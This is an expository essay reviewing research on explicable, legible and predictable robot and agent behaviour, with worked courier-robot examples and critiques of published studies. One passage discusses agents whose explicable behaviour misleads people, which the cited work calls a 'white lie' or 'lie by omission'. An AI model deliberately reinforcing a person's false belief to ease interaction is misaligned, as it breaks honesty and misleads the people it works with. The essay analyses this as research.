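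It would be worrying if an agent sought out slippery roads for their own sake, but the exact formula prevents this. On average, ln T_H and H(T_A) add up to the negative of a divergence between the true outcomes and the believed ones, so their average sum is never above zero. The entropy term can only cancel the penalty for a place the person already knows to be unpredictable. If u_H is learned badly, the two terms may no longer balance.

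To learn u_H, the agent shows a person two short stretches of its own behaviour and asks which was more expected. The method assumes that the person's answers are noisy in the same way as their predictions:

P(first more expected) = exp(sum of u_H over the first) / [exp(sum over the first) + exp(sum over the second)]

Training runs in a loop. The agent tries out its current policy and stores what happened. It uses these records to train a neural network that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. This network supplies T_A. The agent then picks pairs of segments that it is unsure about, asks the person to compare them, and adjusts u_H to fit the answers. Once it has enough new data, it recalculates the rewards in its old records and improves its policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method.

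### Is the surrogate reward unique?

Gong and Zhang claim to prove that exactly one surrogate reward reproduces the person's expectations. They define it as u_H(s,a) = ln T_H(s′|s,a) + ln π_H(a|s). The right-hand side depends on the next state, s′, which is not an argument of u_H. Suppose the colleague thinks the tunnel doors open nine times in ten. The transition term for entering the tunnel should then be ln 0.9 if the doors open and ln 0.1 if they stay shut, but a function of only the state and the action must have the same value in both cases.

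Making the next state an input to the function would fix this gap. Alternatively, because the policy search needs only averages, u_H could use the average of ln T_H over what actually happens, which is about −1.20 if the doors open half the time. But the proof is meant to show that the function reproduces the person's own expectations about trajectories, and this second version generally would not.

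The proof also has to rule out adding a constant to u_H at every step, which it does by requiring one formula to hold for trajectories of every length. The human feedback may not rule this out. If the two segments in a comparison are equally long, the constant adds the same amount to both and the predicted answer doesn't change.

The constant can still affect what the agent does. In a task that ends at the goal, a bonus at every step encourages the agent to take longer, while a penalty encourages it to finish sooner. Gong and Zhang can't find the unique function in practice, because they would have to optimise over all pairs of trajectories, so they "simply normalize the learned rewards". Normalising fixes the scale by convention, so a λ of 2 in their experiments does not mean the same as a λ of 2 in the courier example.

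### Pits, ice and sand

The first experiments used simulated people, whose mistaken beliefs Gong and Zhang could choose. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven area with some random error in each movement. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal and smaller rewards for moving towards it. It loses 100 points for falling into a pit and one point for every step.

In the first two domains, the simulated person wrongly believes that the agent is more likely to slip near the pit. In the other two, the agent can take an icy road or a sandy one. The person thinks the agent slips on ice and copes well with sand, but it is actually good on ice. In the third domain it can easily get stuck in the sand, and in the fourth the sand only slows it down.

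Gong and Zhang compared their agent with three others. One pursued only the task reward, and another learned only from the person's expectations. The third used policy shaping, which learns one policy from the reward and another from the expectations, then multiplies the probabilities they give each action.

In the first two domains, the explicable agent made a detour around the pit, which was neither the shortest route nor the one the person expected. In the fourth, it took the sandy road as expected, although that was slower. In the third, it went against the expectation and took the ice. Policy shaping, which multiplies the probabilities from the two policies, failed badly in the third domain. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the result is an even split, whether the wrong choice would waste a minute or ruin the whole task.

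The override follows from the size of the stakes, not from a separate rule. If building work made the hall take 30 minutes, the courier with λ at 2 would use it less than once in 40,000 trips, even though its colleague still expected it to. A large enough λ would send the courier back into the hall. Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand for each domain, to between 2.0 and 2.8, and found that higher values brought the behaviour closer to what the person expected. The agent's good decisions in the third domain therefore depended partly on their choice of λ.

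The explicability scores in the results can't be negative divergences, as Gong and Zhang say they are, because a negative divergence is never above zero and the explicable agent's average scores range from 92 to 95. The published formula includes an unspecified constant that could in principle raise every score, but in the exact formula that constant is zero because both models start from the same states. A constant also would not explain why the scores follow the task returns so closely. In the third domain, for example, policy shaping had an average return of −178.76 and an explicability score of −181.46.

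In all 16 cases, the score equals the return or is slightly below it, most likely because the score is the return minus the penalty. If so, the difference between them is the penalty, and a smaller penalty means more explicable behaviour. The table below gives the average return, with that difference in brackets.

| Domain | Explicable policy search | Task reward only | Expectations only | Policy shaping |
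|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pit | 95.5 (0.7) | 97.5 (4.9) | 74.5 (1.5) | 93.9 (4.7) |
| 2: pit, moved | 94.1 (2.0) | 95.7 (4.7) | 23.3 (2.3) | 95.6 (4.9) |
| 3: ice, bad sand | 96.8 (2.1) | 94.5 (2.6) | −50.8 (0.03) | −178.8 (2.7) |
| 4: ice, slow sand | 92.4 (0.2) | 93.3 (2.5) | 26.5 (0.03) | 90.1 (0.0) |

On this reading, the explicable agent came closest to the person's expectations in the first two domains but not in the last two, although Gong and Zhang report that it had the highest explicability in all four. This reading is more plausible than the published one, since an agent that learns only from expectations should match them more closely than one that overrides them. The main result still holds. The explicable agent earned at most two points less return than the agent that pursued only reward, and its penalty was smaller in every domain.

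Gong's doctoral thesis, *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (2022), includes this work but doesn't settle the question, because its explicability table is an exact copy of its table of returns.

### Braking on sleet

For their study with people, Gong and Zhang used a simulated car on a motorway. The car ahead slows down abruptly on a sleety day, when braking works poorly and changing lanes is safer. They recruited 15 people online to train the agents and excluded one who failed a check. Of the remaining 14, 12 chose a car that slowed down effectively as the braking behaviour they would expect on sleet.

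Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely something is when it comes easily to mind, because drivers mostly remember ordinary conditions. But the participants had just watched the same car brake on a normal road, which may have influenced them at least as much. Either way, most had a mistaken expectation that could cause a crash. *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, an earlier version of the work, warns that such biases can skew feedback and pull an agent away from its intended purpose. The objective keeps the designers' task reward for this reason.

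The participants also rated how much aspects of driving mattered to them, and these ratings became the weights in the task reward. They rated distance to the car in front highest, at 4.57 out of 5. New participants then watched the three trained agents and rated each from 1 to 10.

| Agent | What it did | Average rating | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 | 11.0 |
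| Expectations only | Braked and stayed in lane, dangerously close | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Task reward only | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |

Eleven people gave valid ratings. (The thesis gives the number as 15 but reports the same averages, and the published statistics fit 11.) Gong and Zhang tested the 33 ratings with an analysis of variance, which checks whether averages differ by more than chance would explain, and found a significant difference (p = 0.037). That test treats the ratings as if they came from 33 different people, but each person rated all three agents, so one generous or harsh rater affected all three averages. The analysis should have accounted for this, and doing so could make the result stronger or weaker.

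The test also shows only that the three averages are not all equal. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, again assuming independence, gives a p of about 0.02 for the difference between the explicable agent and the one that changed lanes at once. For the explicable agent and the one that only braked, p is about 0.1, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Gong and Zhang say they show which agent people preferred, but people can prefer a car for its safety as well as for doing what they expected. The agent trained only on expectations should have been the least surprising of the three, yet it came second, perhaps because raters marked it down for nearly hitting the car in front. The study suggests that people like a compromise between expected and safe driving, but it doesn't show that the compromise was closer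 to what they expected.

### Copying what people do themselves

Researchers who build game-playing agents use almost the same objective for a different purpose. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, have the agent maximise

expected reward − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ, the anchor policy, is a neural network trained to imitate human players. (In this formula, τ is a policy and has nothing to do with trajectories.) The penalty grows as the agent's moves depart from those a person would make in the same position. If the anchor treats all moves as equally likely, the method reduces to a standard model of noisily rational players, with λ as the inverse of β.

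An imitation network alone tends to play worse than the people it imitates, because it learns their moves without learning to look ahead. Jacob and colleagues combined it with a search that looks ahead but stays close to the network's predictions. This raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. These gains are small, but the agents became much stronger, winning more than 85% of games against the network alone.

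They also tested the method in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, write down their moves in secret and reveal them together. Players need one another's support to advance. In the version they used, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than search without an anchor.

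Behaving explicably always takes the courier extra minutes, but the Diplomacy agent scored higher when it played slightly more like a human. The result in Diplomacy depends on the other players, so an agent gains from moves that fit their habits. Gong and Zhang's agents had an observer who never did anything that affected the result, so meeting expectations could only lower their reward, apart from any help it gave in learning.

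Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then used self-play to train agents called Diplodocus, anchoring them to human play throughout. They ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one agent and six people. Seven equally good players would each average about 14% of the score.

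| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to play against the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, trained by self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are about four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues say the scores don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and it fits the poor results of self-play agents with human partners in Hanabi and *Overcooked*. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

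Diplodocus's own moves are only loosely tied to human play. When it predicts the other players, it assumes a range of λ values up to 0.1. It chooses its own moves with a λ of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 so that its openings look more like a person's. The benefit therefore seems to come more from predicting people well than from being easy for them to predict.

Hu and colleagues applied the idea to Hanabi, the card game of hints, with an anchor trained on about 235,000 online games. They also kept their agent close to the anchor while it learned to play with a simulated human partner, since it might otherwise learn odd moves that work with the simulation but confuse real people. Fifty-six players of mixed ability then each played with three partners. Their average score was 17.2 with this agent, 16.7 with a version trained without the penalty, and 14.5 with a human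 expert they didn't know.

The difference between the two agents was not significant, so the penalty may not have helped. In a second experiment, experts alternated between the agents for up to 20 games and averaged 22.2 points with the regularised one and 21.2 with the other, a difference that is at best suggestive (p = 0.097). The clearest contrast was among self-described experts, who averaged 23.1 points with another human expert and 19.3 with the regularised agent. Hu and colleagues think this is because experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, which players from the site that supplied the training games may not share.

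### What people do and what they expect of a machine

In these games, a policy that imitates people is a reasonable approximation of what people expect. The Diplomacy players knew that each game contained one agent, but not which player it was, so they had good reason to expect human moves from everyone. A person who knows their partner is a machine may expect different behaviour.

Suppose that when the courier's colleagues carry parcels themselves, they take the courtyard 85% of the time because they like the fresh air, the hall 10% and the tunnel 5%. If the robot uses their habits as its anchor, with λ at 2, it will take the courtyard on about 88% of trips and the hall on 4%. But its colleague doesn't assume that the robot shares this preference and expects it to take the hall, so the robot would usually act as a person would but not as its colleague expects.

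Data on what people do are much easier to get than data on what they expect. Recordings of online games and traffic already exist, while Gong and Zhang had to ask their participants to compare one pair of clips after another. This probably explains why most later work has used human behaviour as the reference point. None of the game experiments asked players what they expected the agent to do, so they can't show how often people's expectations differ from what people do.

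The data can still be hard to find, and recent work has tried to manage with less. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses a large set of human Hanabi games to build human-like stand-ins that researchers can pair with their agents for testing. It calls for methods that use limited human data well, and says that the stand-ins still need direct testing against people. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes human-like reinforcement learning as an open and underexplored problem. Designers can write penalties by hand for behaviour such as spinning or shaking, which takes a lot of work, or imitate human data, which tends to limit the agent's performance.

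*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies a KL penalty to driving. A simulated driver learns by self-play over 20 billion steps, while the penalty discourages it from departing from a fixed network that imitates recorded human drivers. The penalty applies in the situations the simulated driver reaches, which the recorded drivers may never have faced.

That work also reverses the divergence, to D_KL(τ ‖ π). The version used for Diplomacy mainly penalises an agent for taking actions that people rarely take, whereas the reversed version mainly penalises it for neglecting common ones. Jacob and colleagues, who encountered both versions in their methods, did not find the choice critical. For the courier, however, with the colleague's original expectations as the anchor and λ at 2, reversing the divergence changes the best mixture to about 42% hall, 38%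 courtyard and 20% tunnel, so the robot would take the least expected route twice as often.

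## Explicable as fitting some account the person already holds

A colleague who sees the courier robot enter the tunnel may start to wonder whether they understand the robot at all. The definitions based on distance and on probability do not account for this doubt, because they compare the robot's behaviour with a single model the person has of it and assume the person keeps believing that model however badly it fits.

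In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) allow the person to hold several models at once, each a possible account of what the agent is doing and why. The person assigns a probability to each model, including an extra one, M₀, for the possibility that the agent has broken down or is doing something the person hasn't thought of. As the person watches the agent, they update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The behaviour is explicable to the extent that the probability stays on the known accounts rather than shifting to M₀.

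### Scoring the three routes

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an account M after the person has seen some behaviour is

P(M | behaviour) = P(M) · P(behaviour | M) / [sum of P(M) · P(behaviour | M) over all accounts]

and the explicability score is whatever the unknown account leaves over:

explicability = 1 − P(M₀ | behaviour)

The unknown account, M₀, gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random. A known account makes some behaviours more likely than others. It becomes more probable if the agent does something likely under it, and loses probability to M₀ if the agent does something very unlikely under it. The researchers assume that people start by giving M₀ less probability than the other accounts.

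Suppose the courier's colleague is 90% sure that the robot is trying to take the route the colleague believes is quickest, and assigns the other 10% to an unknown account. Under the known account, the hall, courtyard and tunnel have the same probabilities as before (0.705, 0.260 and 0.035). Under the unknown account, each route has a probability of one third.

| Route | Known account: 0.9 · probability | Unknown account: 0.1 · ⅓ | Explicability |
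|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.635 | 0.033 | 0.95 |
| Courtyard | 0.234 | 0.033 | 0.875 |
| Tunnel | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.49 |

After seeing the robot take the tunnel, the colleague thinks it slightly more likely than not that they have misunderstood it.

The hall and the courtyard score nearly the same, although the colleague thinks the hall is almost three times as likely. If a robot adds to each route's true time a penalty of k minutes multiplied by the final probability of M₀, it takes the tunnel when k is below about 2.6, the courtyard when k is between 2.6 and 27, and the hall only when k is higher. The robot thus switches to the hall at about ten times the weight at which it leaves the tunnel, because a trip through the courtyard already leaves the colleague with little doubt. With the cost-difference distance, it switched at only four times that weight.

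### When it agrees with the distance score

Sreedharan and colleagues show that their definition includes the older one as a special case. It needs three assumptions: the person has only one known account, they judge the whole plan after it ends, and they expect the agent to be noisily rational. The odds that the person's account is right are then

explicability / (1 − explicability) = constant · exp(−β · extra cost)

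where the extra cost is how much more the plan costs than the cheapest one, according to the human's model. For the courier, the odds are 19 to 1 for the hall, 7 to 1 for the courtyard and about 1 to 1 for the tunnel. Each extra minute cuts them by 39%, as it did the route probabilities. The two definitions therefore always rank a given set of plans in the same order.

The researchers also write that the score is proportional to the plan's probability under the known account. That can't be exactly right, since the hall is 20 times as likely as the tunnel but scores only twice as high. The error does not affect the ranking. If β is extremely large, the definition reduces to an even older yes-or-no version, in which a plan is explicable only if it is one of the lowest-cost plans in the human's model.

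### A route nobody predicted

The definitions give different results when the person has a second account. Suppose the colleague has heard that the robot sometimes carries medical samples and avoids people when it does. They give this account a probability of 0.1, the quickest-route account 0.8 and the unknown 0.1. If the robot is carrying samples, they think there is a 90% chance it will take the tunnel and a 5% chance it will take each of the other routes.

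The two known accounts now contribute 0.028 and 0.090 to the tunnel's probability, and the unknown account contributes 0.033, so the tunnel's explicability rises from 0.49 to 0.78. Yet before the trip the colleague would have given the tunnel a probability of only 15% and would have predicted the hall.

This is fairly close to the idea behind task labels, and it is open to the objection that Chakraborti and colleagues make to them, that people can label an action they did not expect. But unlike labels, the Bayesian score gives little credit for a far-fetched account. If the colleague had given the samples story a probability of only 0.01, the tunnel would have scored 0.55.

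The account that explains the behaviour can also be false, so explicable behaviour can leave a person with a new mistaken belief. The robot may be carrying an ordinary parcel and have chosen the tunnel because it is quick. After the trip, the colleague thinks there is a 59% chance that it is carrying samples, and may keep out of its way for no reason.

Sreedharan and colleagues recognise that explicable behaviour can mislead, and suggest that it amounts to a white lie when the agent's real model is not among the person's accounts, because the agent reinforces a wrong belief to make the interaction easier. Their formula measures deception as the negative of the probability the person assigns to the agent's real model. That probability is then zero whatever the agent does, so the formula cannot distinguish a misleading trip from a harmless one.

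They also describe a milder policy, a lie by omission, in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the person expects. This would not help the courier, which has only one best route.

### How other routes affect the score

Sreedharan and colleagues ran three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test properties that distinguish their definition from earlier ones. All three used pictures of an office robot on a grid.

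The first property is that a plan's explicability depends on what else the agent could have done. A detour should be more surprising if the agent passed up many better routes than if it passed up only a few. The researchers showed people two nearly identical maps side by side, with the same detour on both, but one map had room for more routes close to the direct one. Participants rated the detour on each map from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising).

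The researchers considered answers from 34 people but analysed only the 22 who had said they expected a straight line. These 22 gave the detour an average score of 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). This agrees with the prediction, but the difference is small and only just significant, and the exclusions removed about a third of the sample.

That prediction doesn't always follow from the definition, because adding a route also spreads the unknown account's probability over one more possibility. If the courier's building gained a fourth route that the colleague thought was as quick as the hall, the tunnel's score would fall from 0.49 to 0.43. If the colleague thought the new route took 15 minutes, the score would rise to 0.56, although it is hard to see why adding a useless route should make the tunnel more understandable.

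Suppose the robot could do 1,000 things, nearly all of them aimless wandering that the known account practically rules out. Under the unknown account, the tunnel then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, so its explicability is over 0.99. Anyone who uses the score therefore has to decide first which behaviours count as possible. In one calculation, the researchers counted the roughly 23 paths that the rules of the grid allowed.

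The second property is that it shouldn't matter whether one account explains the behaviour or several do. Thirty-four people saw a robot start along a path that could lead to either coffee or mail, and 35 others saw one start along a path that could lead only to coffee. The researchers told everyone that the robot might also be doing something they did not know about. By their calculation, the two starts had explicability scores of 0.991 and 0.990. (The starting probabilities they printed add up to only 0.9, but the two scores are close wherever the missing tenth goes.)

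The researchers removed people who misidentified the possible goals, which left 32 in one group and 31 in the other. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.2 for the path with two possible goals and 1.9 for the path with one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.4), which the researchers take as support. But a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference, and they did not test whether the averages were close enough to count as equal.

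*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, the 2021 version of the work, calls its user studies preliminary and says that the new properties need further validation.

### Legibility and the temptation to exaggerate

The third study concerned legibility. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave legible behaviour its original formal definition. The observer has a list of possible goals and expects the robot to move efficiently towards whichever one it has. The legibility of a movement is the probability that the observer gives to the real goal after seeing only the start:

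legibility = P(real goal | movement so far)

A robot that maximises this quantity over the whole movement, with the most weight on the early part, will exaggerate its motion. To show that it is reaching for the object on the right, it swings further right than it needs to. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* points out that exaggeration is also a principle of Disney animation, and that here it follows directly from the mathematics.

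The formula doesn't limit the exaggeration. Suppose a colleague thinks a courier robot is equally likely to be going to the laboratory or the office. The robot sets off over a loading ramp, which is an absurd route. The colleague would have given it a 1 in 1,000 chance of going that way to the laboratory, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of going that way to the office. The ramp is extremely legible by the original definition, because the laboratory is now 99% likely.

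In practice, the colleague would probably think something has gone wrong. If they start with a 10% probability for the unknown account, and the ramp has a 10% probability under that account, then the probability of the laboratory after the ramp is only 4%, and nearly all the rest goes to the unknown account.

Dragan and Srinivasa had already encountered this problem in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). They limited how far a robot's movement could stray from what the observer expected, and tested the results on novices. More exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to the limit, but beyond it people became confused and significantly less confident that they knew the goal. The unknown account gives a possible reason for the limit, which Dragan and Srinivasa had to add as a separate constraint.

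In the Bayesian framework, legibility is the total probability of the known accounts with the correct goal. These are only some of the known accounts, so a plan's legibility can never exceed its explicability, and an inexplicable plan is always illegible.

To test this, Sreedharan and colleagues showed people a robot taking either a roundabout path or a sensible one, and asked what its goal was. Under the grid's rules, a robot on the roundabout path could no longer reach the mail, so by the original definition the path clearly indicated that the goal was the coffee. The researchers also mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and drew a plant and a rubbish bin on the map without comment. Of the 30 people who saw the roundabout path and passed the checks, 27 said the goal was neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw the sensible path, 28 correctly named the coffee.

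This contrast doesn't show that the roundabout path was inexplicable. The researchers had placed an extra object in the direction of each path, so participants may have decided that the robot was going to the plant or the bin. They would then have had an account of its behaviour, though a wrong one. Asking how surprised they were, as the other two studies did, would have helped to settle this.

### Predictability and odd first moves

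An observer who knows the goal may still not know how the agent will reach it. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the predictability of a plan after its first t actions as

P(remaining actions | goal, first t actions)

If the observer expects the agent to be noisily rational, the probability they assign to the rest of the plan after seeing its first t actions is exp(−β · cost of the rest of the plan), divided by the sum of the same quantity over every possible way to finish. When t is zero, this is the probability that the observer guesses the whole plan in advance.

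Suppose the courier's tunnel and courtyard routes begin at the same side door, while the hall route begins elsewhere. Before the robot moves, the colleague would have a 26% chance of being right if they predicted the courtyard. Once the robot has gone through the side door, that chance rises to 88%, while the tunnel remains unlikely at 12%.

In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues instead define predictability by how many ways the person thinks the agent could finish, with fewer ways making it more predictable. By that count, the side door leaves two possibilities, whichever one the robot then chooses. Counting is easier, but it gives the same result whether one possibility is nearly certain or both are equally likely.

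Fisac and colleagues' planner chooses the start and the rest of a plan together. In their main example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5, after which the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 is hard to guess. Beginning at target 1 instead makes the route longer and may look slightly odd at first, but people can then readily see that the robot will continue through 2, 3, 4 and 5.

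In an online experiment, 200 people watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the others. One robot took the shortest route, another planned its route to be predictable after one target, and a third planned to be predictable after two. The model's forecast of how often people would guess correctly correlated at 0.87 with their actual accuracy. People generally predicted best when they had seen the number of targets the robot had planned for. But the researchers had picked the layouts with the largest theoretical gains, so ordinary tasks would probably benefit less.

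The opening moves of the robot that planned for two targets were so strange that they confused and frustrated many participants, even those who then predicted the rest well. Participants predicted this robot more accurately than the one that planned for one target, but the difference was not significant, and people who had seen two targets did not clearly prefer either robot. The researchers suggest that a robot should aim for some predictability at every stage, including its first moves.

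In a second experiment, 14 people had to predict a large robot's movements to do their own part of a job. The robot switched off five power sources in turn, and each participant steered a toy robot by phone to jam the alarms on the last three before the large robot reached them. Participants succeeded significantly more often when the large robot planned its route so that they could predict the rest after seeing its first target than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the predictable robot. As in the 2015 tea experiment, a slightly inefficient movement helped the team.

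### One property without the others

The robot's paths in Sreedharan and colleagues' office example show how the three properties differ. A floor manager watches the robot and thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail, though it could be doing something else.

A path that makes sense for either goal is explicable, because it fits at least one account the manager already holds. It isn't legible, because the manager can't tell which goal the robot has, and it isn't very predictable if the routes to the two goals later divide.

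Another path takes the robot into a corridor that is an equally poor way to reach either goal. The manager can't explain the choice or infer the goal from it, but the robot really has only one way to continue, so its next steps are predictable.

A third path is a long detour after which the robot can no longer reach the mail. This path is legible by the original definition, since coffee is the only goal left, but it is inexplicable. If several equally short routes lead on to the coffee, the manager also can't predict which one the robot will take. A path can be legible but inexplicable in this way only if the manager is certain that coffee and mail are the only possible goals.

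### Judging a plan before it ends

A person watching the robot judges its explicability repeatedly, and that judgment can rise or fall. With the colleague's original two accounts, the courier's explicability is 0.80 when it goes through the side door. It rises to 0.875 if the robot then crosses the courtyard and falls to 0.49 if it enters the tunnel.

Researchers therefore have to decide how to score an unfinished plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call it explicable if at least one possible completion is explicable, and note that a more pessimistic observer would require every completion to be. An optimist would give the side door the courtyard's score, while a pessimist would give it the tunnel's. Sreedharan and colleagues average over the possible completions, which gives the 0.80.

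They also give each step of a plan a weight. The earlier work on explicability puts all the weight on the last step, legibility puts most of it on the first few, and Fisac and colleagues' predictability puts all of it on step t. The right weighting depends on when the person has to act. The colleague waiting at the far end of the hall needs to know about the tunnel before they start walking, but a manager who reads the robot's log in the evening can judge the whole trip at once. Predictability no longer applies for that manager, because the trip is already over.

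The person should also update how likely they think each account is before they predict the next step. The colleague in the earlier example thinks the robot may be carrying samples. Once it goes through the side door, that account becomes more likely, and the chance that the robot takes the tunnel is 38%. The formula that Sreedharan and colleagues print for predictability weights each account by its starting probability, which would give only 24%. The difference is largest when the first few steps reveal a lot about which account is right.

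The framework also has trouble with repeated trips. If the colleague has only the quickest-route account and carries their updated beliefs over to the next day, a second trip through the tunnel scores 0.09, down from 0.49 on the first. People would more likely get used to the tunnel route. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explicability needs more care over long periods, and suggest that people form a new account to explain the first surprise and use it to judge later ones. The framework has no step for forming a new account, so M₀ can only indicate that one is missing.

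### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What it compares | What the agent must know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (Kulkarni and colleagues) | The agent's plan and the closest plan the person expects | The human's model, and which differences people notice | Different distances can favour different plans |
| Task labels (Zhang and colleagues) | The actions people can label and all the actions in the plan | How people label example plans | People can often see the purpose of an action they never expected |
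| Matching probabilities (Gong and Zhang) | How often the agent follows each path and how likely the person thinks it is | The person's probability for each path, or enough of their comparisons to learn it | An agent can lose marks for being more regular than an unsure person expects |
| Known accounts (Sreedharan and colleagues) | The person's known accounts and an unknown one | Every account the person holds, its probability and the range of possible behaviour | A false account can explain the behaviour, and the score depends on what counts as possible |
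| Legibility (Dragan and colleagues) | The real goal and the other goals on the person's list | The list, and how the person expects the agent to pursue each goal | Absurd detours score well if the person never doubts the list |
| Predictability (Fisac and colleagues) | The rest of the plan and the other ways to finish | The costs as the person sees them, and how much of the plan they have seen | The first moves may baffle the person |

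Chakraborti and colleagues warn that people asked whether they expected an action may instead report whether they liked it, which is a problem for any definition whose data come from people's judgements. A person may not want a robot to vacuum while they sleep, or may not expect anyone to design a robot that vacuums at night, and the two reactions are hard to tell apart. Chakraborti's team considers the studies by Zhang's and Kulkarni's teams noticeably open to this confusion.

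### Language models as stand-in observers

The agent must get much of the knowledge it needs from people, which is slow and expensive. A robot could instead ask a language model how a human observer would see its plan. In the test by Verma and colleagues, GPT-4's answers matched people's well until the researchers added that the observer couldn't see the robot.

People may not be a reliable standard for this comparison, at least for explicability. The figure of at least 69% agreement with the researchers' answers is an average over four kinds of behaviour with very different results. On the yes-or-no questions, people gave the intended answer 83% of the time for predictable behaviour, 80% for legible behaviour and 75% for deliberately obscure behaviour, but only 44% for explicable behaviour, slightly below chance. The figure for explicable behaviour ranged from 30% to 60% across the five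 settings.

The wording may partly explain why participants' answers differed from the researchers'. In one situation, participants read that obstacles blocked the short path and that the robot knew this but they did not. They then had to say whether the robot's detour would look as expected. To answer as intended, they had to ignore something they had just read, which is harder than watching a robot without the information. In several settings, a language model could not match both the researchers' answers and most people's.

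The evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people is also weaker than it looks. Verma and colleagues relied partly on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two sets of numbers. It does not compare answers question by question, so two observers who said yes equally often, but to different questions, could appear to agree.

GPT-4 did worse on all four kinds of behaviour when the researchers added an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot that the observer could not read. In a follow-up, 20 people watched videos of a real robot that picked up a block and stepped towards one of two goals. With an unreadable label on the robot, 85% still recognised the movement as legible. When the researchers blurred the picture so that nobody could see the robot properly, 75% correctly chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images responded that it could not see the robot,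 but still answered the question about the robot's behaviour incorrectly.

Newer models may well avoid such mistakes, but the test used only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about a typical observer. To use the Bayesian definition, the courier would need a stand-in that could list the accounts a particular colleague holds and estimate how likely the colleague thinks each one is, including the possibility that the colleague is wrong about the robot.

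## Whether to meet the expectation or change it by explaining

So far the courier has chosen its route without saying anything about it. If it can message its colleague, it no longer has to choose between taking the tunnel and meeting the colleague's expectation, because it can take the tunnel and explain why. It can also compromise by taking a slightly slower route that needs less explaining.

### Finding the smallest explanation

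*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explaining as changing the person's model of the agent. The agent tells the person about some of the differences between that model and its own, until no plan looks better to the person than the one the agent has chosen. Everything it tells them has to be true according to its own model.

The agent could simply send its whole model, but Kambhampati (2019), in *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration*, objects that this would be costly to send and, more importantly, too much for a person to take in. The 2017 method therefore looks for the smallest set of corrections that will do:

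1. List every difference between the two models.
2. Correct one difference in the human's model and work out the cheapest plan in the corrected model.
3. If the agent's plan is equally cheap there, stop. That correction is the explanation.
4. Otherwise try the other single corrections, then pairs, and so on.

To save time, the search first tries corrections to actions that appear in the agent's plan or in the plan the person expects.

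The courier and its colleague disagree about three times, so the search has three single corrections to try.

| What the robot tells its colleague | Tunnel | Courtyard | Hall | What looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 | 6 | Hall |
| The courtyard takes 7 minutes | 12 | 7 | 6 | Hall |
| The hall takes 9 minutes | 12 | 8 | 9 | Courtyard |
| The tunnel takes 6 minutes | 6 | 8 | 6 | Tunnel and hall |
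| The tunnel takes 6 and the hall 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 | Tunnel |

The fact about the tunnel is enough by this definition, because the tunnel then ties with the hall. The colleague can see that the tunnel is a sensible choice, but has no reason to predict it over the hall. If they need to know where to wait, the robot should tell them about the hall as well. The noisily rational colleague with β at 0.5 gives the tunnel a probability of 3.5% at first, 42% after the first fact and 63% after the second. Adding the true time for the courtyard would lower it to 55%, so telling the colleague everything can make the robot harder to predict.

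A small explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and the smallest explanation is that it must do so before it can drive. If the person later learns that the torso must also be down, the plan looks wrong again, because they now expect a separate step for lowering it. To prevent this, the agent can give a longer explanation that will still hold whatever the person learns later, in this case that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

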